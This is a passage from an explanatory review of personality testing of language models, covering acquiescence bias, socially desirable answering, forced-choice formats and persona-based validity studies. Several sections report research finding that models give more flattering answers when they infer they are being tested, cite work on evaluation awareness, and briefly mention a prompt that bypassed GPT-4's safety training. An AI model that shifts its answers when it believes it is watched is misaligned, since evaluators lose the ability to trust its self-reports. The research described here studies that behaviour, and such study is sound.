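| Extraversion | +0.81 | 90% | −0.75 | 13% |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | 81% | −0.69 | 16% |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | 84% | −0.82 | 9% |

Bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, but only 9 to 16 per cent of those between people.

Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, which raises the correlation. Without these models, it still ranges from +0.55 to +0.74, corresponding to bias shares of about 78 to 87 per cent. Negation could also raise the correlation, since many reverse-keyed items contain a "not" or "don't" that a model might overlook. When Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without negation, the correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08.

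The confidence intervals around these correlations are probably too narrow, because Meyer and colleagues count different sizes of one model family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as separate respondents even though they share much of their training. However, the gap between models and people is far too wide for this to explain.

### How bias can look like reliability

Bias also affects how consistent a test's items are with one another. To study this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 risk-preference instruments that 1,507 people had completed for an earlier study. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries labelled A and B. Someone who likes risk chooses the riskier lottery whichever label it has, while someone who merely favours the label "B" chooses B every time.

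Meyer and colleagues coined the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items or tasks on which the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions. On a questionnaire, this is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, $q$. Across their 29 instruments, counting each Big Five trait as one, $q$ ranged from zero to one half.

The correlation between $q$ and the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 in models but only −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' inter-item correlations averaged 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which a researcher would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the items barely correlated for models. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on balanced ones.

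The response equation explains the difference. Once the points on reverse-keyed items have been turned round, the trait raises or lowers every item together. The bias does so only for items with the same key, and pulls items with opposite keys apart. For a long test, the average covariance between two items is approximately

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2(1 - 2q)^2$$

The next table applies this formula to the neuroticism results, setting the covariance on an all-forward test to 1.

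| Reverse-keyed items | Models (bias share 84%) | People (bias share 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Agreement bias counts fully towards consistency when every item on a test is forward-keyed, but contributes nothing when forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are balanced. Any consistency that remains on a balanced test must therefore come from something else.

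Alpha fell to −0.52 on one of the behavioural tasks. On a balanced ten-item test, each item has the same key as four other items and the opposite key to five. If only bias varies, more of the correlations between items are negative than positive.

Models sometimes still answer consistently when a scale's keys are balanced. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered every item 30 times with normal randomness, and Contreras averaged the answers. Alpha was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, although four of the nine items on each scale are reverse-keyed. Directional bias alone would have made alpha negative on these scales, so the models must also have differed in how they responded to the content.

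Extraversion showed the opposite pattern, with an alpha of 0.17 on the full scale and 0.93 on the forward-keyed items alone. Contreras therefore used only the forward-keyed items in later analyses. This raises alpha but removes the items needed to tell whether the remaining consistency comes from extraversion or from agreement regardless of content.

The results of these two studies may differ because of their methods as well as their models. Averaging 30 random answers retains information about how strongly a model prefers an answer, which is lost when the randomness is turned off. Meyer and colleagues consider it implausible that sampling would change their results substantially, but they did not test this. Contreras's sample also contains more large, recent models, which may be less biased.

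### The proprietary models

Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. These models' forward and reverse means were also positively correlated, though less strongly than those of the open models. Meyer and colleagues treat this correlation as descriptive because it is based on only ten models.

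Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Among the open models, bias declined only weakly with model size, and not statistically significantly for any trait.

Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the "average human", a profile built from everyone's mean answers. Averaged over the instruments that have both kinds of item, the absolute bias was 0.09 for this profile, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. This comparison makes the proprietary models look worse than they are, because yea-sayers and nay-sayers cancel out in an average of thousands of people, which leaves the profile less biased than most individuals. The comparison with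 the median person is fairer, and it suggests that the best models of spring 2026 were within or near the ordinary human range on personality items. Models were more biased on the risk instruments than on the personality test, possibly because their training data contain more material about personality tests.

### Why reversing the options left the pattern in place

Meyer and colleagues repeated the consistency analysis with the open models under ten conditions. They varied whether the model saw earlier items, how they read its answer, and whether the options appeared in the usual or reversed order. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

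Two imaginary respondents who ignore the statements show why reversal made so little difference. The table gives their mean answers and estimated bias on a five-point scale.

| Respondent | Usual order: forward, reverse, bias | Reversed order: forward, reverse, bias |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Very Accurate" | 5, 5, +2 | 5, 5, +2 |
| Always the first option | 5, 5, +2 | 1, 1, −2 |

Reversing the order of the answer options does not affect a preference for certain words. It turns a preference for a position from yea-saying into nay-saying, but on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike, so the forward and reverse means still move together and the bias varies as much between models as before. The pattern in Meyer and colleagues' data would therefore remain after reversal whether models favoured a wording or a position.

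Reversing the option order alone cannot rule out a bias towards agreement. Balancing forward- and reverse-keyed items reveals a preference for an option's wording or its position but cannot distinguish the two, so a researcher needs to vary both the option order and the direction of the statements.

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on only half of the items, which nobody appears to have tried. A model that favours the first option would then agree with half of the statements and disagree with the other half, so its preference would no longer look like a trait. A model that favours the words "Very Accurate" would still agree with all of them.

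### What if models are simply alike?

The bias share compares the variation in bias with the variation in the trait, so it can be high either because bias varies a lot between models or because the trait varies little. In the invented example below, bias varies as much among people as among models.

| Population | Standard deviation of trait | Standard deviation of bias | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
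| People | 0.5 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Models | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

These figures are close to the real ones, although the models here are no more biased than the people. Every model might have an agreeableness of about 4.2, and the test might measure it well. A model with a bias of +0.2 would then score 4.4 on the forward-keyed items and, after reverse-scoring, 4.0 on the reverse-keyed ones, both of which are high.

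Independent evidence suggests that models are alike. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 3 per cent of the variance in scores to differences between 244 models. But *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) found stable differences in how ten open models rated words, and directional bias did not explain these differences.

Similarity between models cannot fully explain Meyer and colleagues' results. The absolute size of a model's bias does not depend on how much other models resemble it, and the open models' biases were large. Their trait estimates also clustered near the midpoint of the scale, not at the agreeable and conscientious end where a strong shared profile would put them. Half of the open models have roughly 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so these findings may apply more to small models than to the leading ones. For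 the proprietary models, whose bias was closer to that of ordinary people, similarity could account for much more of the positive correlation.

The claim in the paper's title, that apparent profiles are largely an artifact, therefore holds best for comparisons between models. If most of the variation comes from bias, ranking models on forward-keyed items mostly ranks their biases, even if the models are much alike. The claim is weaker for a single model's default profile, where it depends on how far that model's forward and reverse scores diverge.

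### One model playing many people

Treating each model as one respondent also leaves out the variation that persona prompts can produce. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, given details such as their age, education and position. In all 31 models with this check reported, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were negatively correlated, as they are in people. Net agreement was only 0.24 human standard deviations above the human average, ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite.

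The same kind of model can thus seem to answer mostly from bias when researchers compare default answers, and mostly from content when it plays different people. Personas add variation in the trait, which lowers the share of variation due to bias even if the bias stays the same. The models also wrote all 68 answers in one reply, so they could keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. The questionnaires covered attitudes to change at work, not the Big Five.

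*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with 47 text-generating models, shows that agreeing too much with reverse-keyed items need not be yea-saying. The median model agreed less than people with forward-keyed items, by 1.20 human standard deviations, and more than people with reverse-keyed items, by 1.40. These deviations nearly cancel in the half-sum, but the half-difference shrinks because the models' answers lie closer to the middle of the scale. The median model chose the midpoint 38 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people.

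### Misread statements

The response equation cannot distinguish a biased model from one that misreads reverse-keyed statements. Suppose a model has an extraversion of 4.2 but answers "Have little to say" as if it meant the opposite. Its forward and reverse means are both 4.2, so the formulas give a trait of 3 and a bias of +1.2, which misclassifies a real disposition as bias.

At least one system seems to make this mistake. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of writing text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average rating of 3.86, while people averaged 1.86. It treated most negated statements as though they were positive.

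Misreading is unlikely to explain Meyer and colleagues' results as a whole. Removing the negated items barely changed the correlations, and consistency also collapsed on the balanced behavioural tasks. Reversing a lottery problem only changes which label the riskier option has, so there is no reversed statement to misread.

### Whether the bias is sycophancy

Developers train chat models partly on people's approval, which can make the models sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what the users seem to want to hear. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy causes acquiescence. If sycophancy made models agree regardless of content, most models should lean towards agreement, but their biases lay on both sides of zero. If it instead made models give answers that look good, a model would agree with "Trust others" and disagree with "Yell at people", which would change the trait estimate but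 not the bias estimate.

This is evidence against sycophancy as the only cause, though sycophancy could still contribute in the models that lean towards agreement. Where zero falls also depends on the items. If a test's reverse-keyed statements are so extreme that hardly anyone would endorse them, an unbiased respondent gets a low reverse mean and appears biased towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues' equation has no term for such differences between items, or for a preference for the midpoint or the ends of the scale.

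A model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size across scales within the same questionnaire, so it is not random noise. It was less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, so a researcher cannot measure it once and subtract it from every later score. Each instrument needs enough reverse-keyed items of its own.

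## Giving the answers that look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will view favourably. Unlike agreeing with every statement, always giving the more flattering answer does not make a respondent contradict itself on reverse-keyed items. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Edwards described the bias in the 1950s as a relationship between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it. Psychologists measure it with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", which sounds admirable but is rarely true without exception.

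### Why reversal and balanced keys miss it

The table uses two extraversion items, the forward-keyed "Make friends easily" and the reverse-keyed "Avoid contacts with others". It shows an invented respondent whose honest rating of both is 3, and how the results change when either bias moves each rating by one point. The last two columns use Meyer and colleagues' formulas for separating the trait from agreement bias.

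| How the respondent answers | Make friends easily | Avoid contacts with others | Estimated extraversion | Estimated agreement bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Too agreeably, whatever the item says | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Too favourably | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Even with balanced keys, flattering answers raise the trait score by a full point without changing the bias estimate. Reversing the options doesn't detect them either, because a respondent who chooses answers for their meaning will choose the same ones in any order.

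In the response equation, social desirability adds a term $s_i$ right beside the trait:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i + s_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The trait $\theta_i$ and the shift $s_i$ from giving answers that look good appear only as a sum, so no mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can separate them. For neuroticism, $s_i$ is negative because low neuroticism looks better.

### More questions, better-looking answers

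*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic evidence of this bias in language models. The researchers used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the IPIP and showed the model between 1 and 20 questions at a time, starting a new session for each batch. A personality test is obvious from twenty questions but hard to recognise from one. The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 runs.

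| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait shifted in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Salecha and colleagues compared models using batches of one and ten items. The shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 70B, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.36 for PaLM 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2 70B. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the randomness of the replies made little difference.

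To find out whether the models recognised the test, the researchers showed them questions from it and asked for the source. With five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. In another experiment, when the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers became more desirable even with one question per prompt, by about as much as when it saw five questions together.

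Salecha and colleagues conclude that models adjust their answers when they infer that they are being evaluated. Their best evidence is the announcement experiment, which changed the answers without a long list of questions. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because GPT-3.5 recognised the survey less often than PaLM 2 but shifted its answers more, and Claude 3 shifted its answers less than Llama 3 although both nearly always recognised the survey.

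GPT-4's scores for single questions are also close to 3, the middle of the scale. It may have given non-committal ratings to isolated statements, and its usual self-description once the purpose was clear. An announcement could have the same effect by making clear that a substantive self-rating is wanted. If so, the model's ordinary profile appears in its answers to the batch of twenty, and very little can be learned from its answers to single questions.

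The tendency to agree with items regardless of their content explains only part of the shift. GPT-4's scores moved by an average of 0.76 points when Salecha and colleagues worded all the items positively, and by 0.37 when they reversed all of them. If agreement bias raised the first figure by as much as it lowered the second, averaging the two would cancel it out. The average is about 0.57 points, three quarters of the shift on the positively worded version.

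### Follow-ups on later models

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) applied a similar design to questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. In April 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 answered each questionnaire as a random member of the public, 100 times with each item alone and 100 times with all the items together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers looked significantly better when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 27. The two exceptions were on the drinking questionnaire, where GPT-4o barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking with the full questionnaire in view.

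O'Malley accepts that recognising a test is only one possible cause. A longer prompt may push the model towards clinical language, or a mixture of items may pull its answers towards the middle of the scale.

Another possibility is that the models answered more realistically when they saw the whole questionnaire. All 14 shifts brought their scores closer to the human averages that O'Malley lists for orientation. The average depression score in the general population is about 3, so 5.6 is much more typical of the public than 17.5. The answers to isolated items therefore can't serve as an unbiased baseline.

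Both designs also detect bias only when a model's answers change. A model that always gave the best-looking answer, even to a lone question, would seem unbiased, so researchers also look at the level of the scores. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models scales designed to detect people who exaggerate their competence and status or their warmth and dutifulness. On the scales they answered consistently enough to interpret, the models mostly presented themselves favorably in both areas.

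GPT-5's profile is desirable on most traits but not all. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, it averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people. It also scored well above people on openness and agreeableness, and well below them on neuroticism. Its extraversion was 3.10, slightly below the human 3.18. A model that chose only the answers that look best would probably have scored higher on extraversion too, as models do when researchers instruct them to make a good impression.

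### Honest and fake-good instructions

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They created 50 personas with known levels of the Big Five traits and described each in sentences with words such as "very" and "a bit". Every model answered as every persona under two instructions. The honest instruction was to answer as honestly as possible, and the fake-good instruction was to give "a really good impression".

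The researchers compared latent scores rather than average ratings. In item response theory, a statistical model estimates the trait score that best accounts for a respondent's whole pattern of answers. For a rating scale, the probability that respondent $i$ chooses option $k$ or higher on item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_j\theta_i - \kappa_{j,k-1})}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the trait score, $a_j$ is how strongly the item reflects the trait (negative for a reverse-keyed item), and the thresholds $\kappa$ mark how hard each option is to reach. The same approach can score a different answer format, which makes the two formats comparable.

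For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues subtracted every persona's honest score from its fake-good score and calculated

$$d_z = \frac{\text{average change across personas}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}$$

with the sign turned round for neuroticism, so that positive values always mean a more desirable profile. If the average change is 0.8 and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.4, $d_z$ is 2. Because of this denominator, a small change that is nearly the same for all personas can yield a very large effect.

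On the rating scale, the instruction to fake good made all five traits look better in all nine models, and the effects were consistently large. Okada and colleagues consider them comparable to the effects seen in people told to fake, although the human figures come from studies that used many different tests and scoring methods.

A model that is told to make a good impression and does so is following instructions. The large effects therefore show how easily a respondent can improve its profile on a rating scale, but they don't establish how much any model does this without being told to.

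### Choosing between equally flattering statements

To make faking harder, Okada and colleagues replaced the ratings with graded forced choice, in which the respondent sees two statements and indicates which describes it better and by how much.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, thirty times each. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ones. An optimisation program then picked 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matching their desirability as closely as possible. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points. One pair sets "Get chores done right away" (conscientiousness) against "Make friends easily" (extraversion), both rated 8.07. Another sets "Cut others to pieces" against "Dislike myself", rated 1.00 and 1.02.

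The respondent answers each pair on a seven-point scale, from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate. In the scoring model, each statement has a utility, $\mu = a\theta$, which is how well it fits the respondent. The answer depends on the difference between the right and left utilities:

$$\eta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose a persona has a conscientiousness of 1 and an extraversion of −0.5, and $a$ is 1 for both statements. With the chores on the left and the friends on the right, $\eta$ is −1.5/√2, or about −1.06, so the persona leans towards the chores. Because the statements are equally desirable, a wish to look good adds the same amount $s$ to both utilities, and $s$ cancels out in the difference.

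Okada and colleagues estimated latent scores from all the comparisons together. Counting how often a respondent picks each trait would not work, because every choice for one trait is a choice against another and the totals always add up to the same number.

The fake-good instruction had a smaller effect with forced choice than on the rating scale in every model. Okada and colleagues treat a $d_z$ of up to 0.2 as negligible, up to 0.5 as a reason for caution, and anything larger as a reason to avoid the format. Most models were above 0.5 on the rating scale and typically fell below it with forced choice. The effect on individual traits often dropped to near zero, though some models kept a noticeable shift.

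However, the forced-choice format gave a less accurate picture of the personas. Under the honest instruction, rating-scale scores often correlated more strongly with the personas' true traits than forced-choice scores did. Most forced-choice correlations were still at least 0.50, which Okada and colleagues regard as acceptable. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having fewer responses, because the same 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

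Matching also has a cost that these correlations only partly capture. In all 30 published pairs, either both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. Let $t$ be a trait score counted towards the desirable end, so that a high value means calm instead of neurotic. If both statements reflect their traits equally strongly, the formula becomes

$$\eta = \pm\frac{|a|\,(t_R - t_L)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

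Raising every $t$ by the same amount does not change the answers. A respondent who is kind, organised, sociable, curious and calm would therefore answer almost exactly like someone average on all five traits. The format suppresses a general improvement in the profile, whether faked or real, and most chat models report a generally desirable profile. The format is better suited to testing whether a model is more agreeable than conscientious.

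Researchers could get some of the missing information from rating scales by comparing statements about one trait that differ in desirability. "Avoid contacts with others" has a desirability rating of 2.17, while "Don't talk a lot" has a nearly neutral 4.98. Someone who wants to look good has a strong reason to deny the first but little reason to deny the second, whereas a real extravert should tend to deny both. The comparison would need human answers as a benchmark, because the first statement is also more extreme.

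### When the flattering answer may be true

Developers train chat models to be helpful and inoffensive, so a model that reports high agreeableness may be describing itself correctly. *Open Character Training* (2025) presents a method for training an assistant to match a written description of its character, such as a loving one. The researchers used the models' choices, rather than questionnaires, to infer which traits the models preferred to express. Training strengthened the desired traits and weakened the opposite ones, so a desirable character can appear in a model's choices as well as in its self-reports.

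The model could also give the same high rating because it learned to describe itself that way in training, separately from how it behaves, or because it detects a test and adjusts its answers. These explanations predict different results.

| Experiment | Accurate self-description | Trained way of talking about itself | Adjustment to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce or conceal the test in prompts of equal length | Same rating | Same rating | Better rating when announced |
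| Observe conduct in separate conversations | Conduct matches the rating | Conduct may differ | Conduct may differ |
| Train the model to act less agreeably, without training its self-descriptions | Rating falls | Rating stays high | Rating stays high if the test is recognisable |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It might be kinder than most people and still exaggerate on a test.

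In a study of 244 models, Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. This comparison can show whether later training produced the profile, but not whether the profile is accurate. Bodroža and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same limit. GPT-4 gave less desirable answers after a prompt bypassed its safety training, but the prompt could have changed the model's behavior, its self-description or both.

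A model's self-descriptions can reflect how it was trained to behave. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), models described behaviours they had acquired through fine-tuning, although nobody had trained them to report those behaviours. A very small addition to a model's parameters was enough to produce this effect. But the internal representations involved were specific to each kind of behaviour, so an accurate report about one behaviour doesn't show that a model's rating of its own agreeableness is accurate.

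Training can also change a model's questionnaire answers without giving it the matching personality. In *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), models trained on examples of high or low traits scored higher or lower on two Big Five inventories, but so did models that only received a prompt. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on essays by people with known profiles. The models' questionnaire answers then varied roughly 15 to 33 per cent less, but no model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits, and Gemma 7B had already matched 3 before fine-tuning. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired the intended personality.

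The pattern Contreras found could come from how models are trained to talk. In the self-reports of 25 models, one broad "good assistant" factor drew on 11 of the 12 qualities the questionnaire was meant to measure. When Contreras asked about the same qualities through scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking in the self-reports. A model with an accurate view of its own helpfulness should give similar answers in both formats, though the scenarios may have measured something slightly different.

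The most direct way to check a model's self-report is to compare it with the model's behaviour, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that reliable Big Five self-reports barely predicted behaviour. The two need to be measured in separate conversations, because a model that still has its rating in context may act to match it.

Testing whether a model adjusts its answers to look good takes more than adding "this is not a test" to the prompt. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were talking to real users, and the models still gave a probability of 15 to 55 per cent that they were being evaluated. O'Malley suggests hiding the questionnaire items among neutral filler, or stating the questionnaire's purpose in one version and concealing it in another of the same length.

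Asking a model whether it recognises the questionnaire isn't enough either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model's internal representation of being tested, its statements about being tested, and the influence of that representation on its output, and finds that one does not reliably predict the others. A model might identify a Big Five questionnaire and answer no differently. Researchers could test for this influence by strengthening or weakening the internal representation while the model answers and checking whether its trait scores change.

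The question itself may also disturb what it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes of internal activity to track states such as happiness and interest in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and compared the readings with the models' own ratings from 0 to 9. Where a rating and its probe were clearly related, the probe explained an average of 2 per cent of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6 per cent when read after it. Asking the question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. Traits may be less easily disturbed than these passing states, but researchers who check self-ratings against a model's internal activity should measure that activity before asking.

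## Whether models' answers fit together as human answers do

Psychologists trust a personality test partly because its scores follow expected patterns. People who score as extraverted on one inventory usually do so on another, they report good moods more often, and their extraversion is only weakly related to how tidy they are. Respondents who agree with everything, or always pick the flattering answer, would struggle to produce all three patterns. Several language models reproduce much of this when they answer as people described to them, which is the best evidence that their scores are meaningful.

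### The case for validity

Serapio-García and colleagues looked for these relationships in 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2023 preprint, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

Calculating a correlation requires many sets of answers, so each model answered as 1,250 "profiles". Each profile combined one of 50 short biographies with one of five introductory phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and one of five wordings of the answer scale. One biography mentions gardening, photography, travel and baking pies. Another describes someone with depression and anxiety who seldom goes out. For every profile, the model rated 419 items, with 300 from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the Big Five Inventory, and 75 from tests of related qualities such as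 mood, aggression, values and creativity.

The table gives average correlations between the two inventories for eight of the models. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

| Model | Same trait on both inventories | Different traits (absolute value) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
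| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

All six base models had same-trait correlations near zero, while the largest instruction-tuned models reached 0.90. The last column helps rule out the possibility that a model simply makes some profiles look better than others. If it did, extraversion on one inventory would correlate about as strongly with agreeableness on the other as with extraversion, and the difference would be close to zero.

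Serapio-García and colleagues require a same-trait correlation of at least 0.60 and a difference of at least 0.40. Five models meet both standards. Two more, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, are borderline because the preprint reports two figures for each, one just below 0.40 and one just above. Even in the best models, different traits correlate at about 0.4, so the profiles still differ partly in some general quality shared by several traits.

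The 1,250 profiles also use only 50 biographies, each repeated 25 times with small changes to the surrounding words. This makes the sample closer to 50 respondents than to 1,250. But a correlation of 0.90 among 50 independent respondents would still have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.83 to 0.94, so the main result doesn't depend on treating all 1,250 profiles as independent.

Personality scores also correlated with the other tests as psychologists would expect. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. But these tests are also questionnaires, so a model that has learned which words go together could rate a profile highly on both "imaginative" and "creative" without having any such disposition. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the abilities behind language understanding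 produce these results.

### Setting a trait to a chosen level

The same researchers tested whether they could set a persona's traits through the prompt. They added adjectives to the biographies at nine levels, such as "extremely introverted", "a bit introverted" and "very extraverted", and gave the model the IPIP-NEO again. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, nearly the full range of the scale. Llama 2-Chat 7B was much harder to steer, and its median neuroticism rose only from 2.97 to 3.50.

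Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt specified only agreeableness, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it specified all five traits.

These experiments have an advantage over the correlations between inventories because the researchers know what score each persona should get. But the adjectives and the items are similar in meaning. A model that is given the description "I'm talkative" and then agrees that it starts conversations has shown that it understood the description, but not that it has the trait.

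### The option order never changed

Serapio-García and colleagues used 30 answer formats, five for each of six tests, and none reversed the scale. Every format lists the options from the low end to the high end, numbering the low end 1. The five versions for each test differ only in phrases such as "how much you agree" and "your level of agreement". A model that tends to choose high numbers, or the last option in a list, would do so in all of them.

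The high correlations are therefore compatible with the failures of option-order symmetry that Gupta and colleagues found. Suppose reversing the options lowers every profile's extraversion score by half a point on both inventories. Every score changes, but the profiles keep their ranking and the correlation stays at 0.90.

### A clinical inventory with built-in checks

Later evidence for validity comes from *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a very different test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Clinicians use the MMPI to assess personality and mental disorders by having people mark 567 statements true or false. The researchers used 15 of its content scales, including anxiety, depression, anger and cynicism, and scales that detect careless or dishonest answering.

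The models answered as 100 personas, first with only a general description and then with an added sentence about one psychological tendency. For depression, the added sentence was mildly gloomy, strongly gloomy or cheerful. The answers of large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families shifted in the expected direction in 98 to 100 per cent of cases with the strong sentences and 95 to 97 per cent with the opposite ones. For most models, the scales had a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8, similar to the human figure.

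The MMPI's built-in checks were also useful. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96 per cent of the statements, which triggered the scale for indiscriminate agreement, so the researchers excluded it. Alpha was also lower among models that another scale flagged for inconsistent answers. Big Five inventories usually lack such scales, so researchers who use them have to detect indiscriminate or inconsistent answers by other means.

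Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the MMPI is valid for large language models, but the evidence is narrower than that. Giving a model the sentence "I negatively evaluate my own prospects" and then finding that it endorses depressed statements mainly tests comprehension. The norms are also different from the clinical ones. The researchers convert a raw score $x$ into

$$T = 50 + 10 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

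where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the comparison group. In clinical use that group consists of people. Here it consists of answers from 41 language models playing personas, so a score of 70 means two standard deviations above other simulated answers. It implies nothing about whether a person with the same answers would need help.

### One actor taking the test many times

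Gupta and colleagues object to any use of personas to validate a test. Alpha and the validity correlations describe a population of respondents, but with personas, one model gives every respondent's answers. They compare this to having one person take the test many times, impersonating a different individual each time, and then declaring that person's own results valid.

A little algebra shows how far the objection reaches. Let $x_{mp}$ be the trait score of model $m$ when it plays persona $p$, and split it into a part that the model brings to every role and a part that depends on the role:

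$$x_{mp} = d_m + v_{mp}$$

Serapio-García and colleagues calculate correlations across personas within a single model, so $d_m$, the model's own disposition if it has one, is the same in every score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. If GPT-4o made every persona score one point too high on agreeableness in both inventories, its correlation would still be 0.90, as long as the scale had room for the extra point. The correlation therefore contains no information about $d_m$.

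The best reply is that the experiment instead supports the claim that a model can portray a described person consistently enough for two inventories to agree. This ability is useful for building a tutoring system with a steady manner or simulating participants for a pilot survey. The first author similarly says in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that models "can reliably change how they mimic personality".

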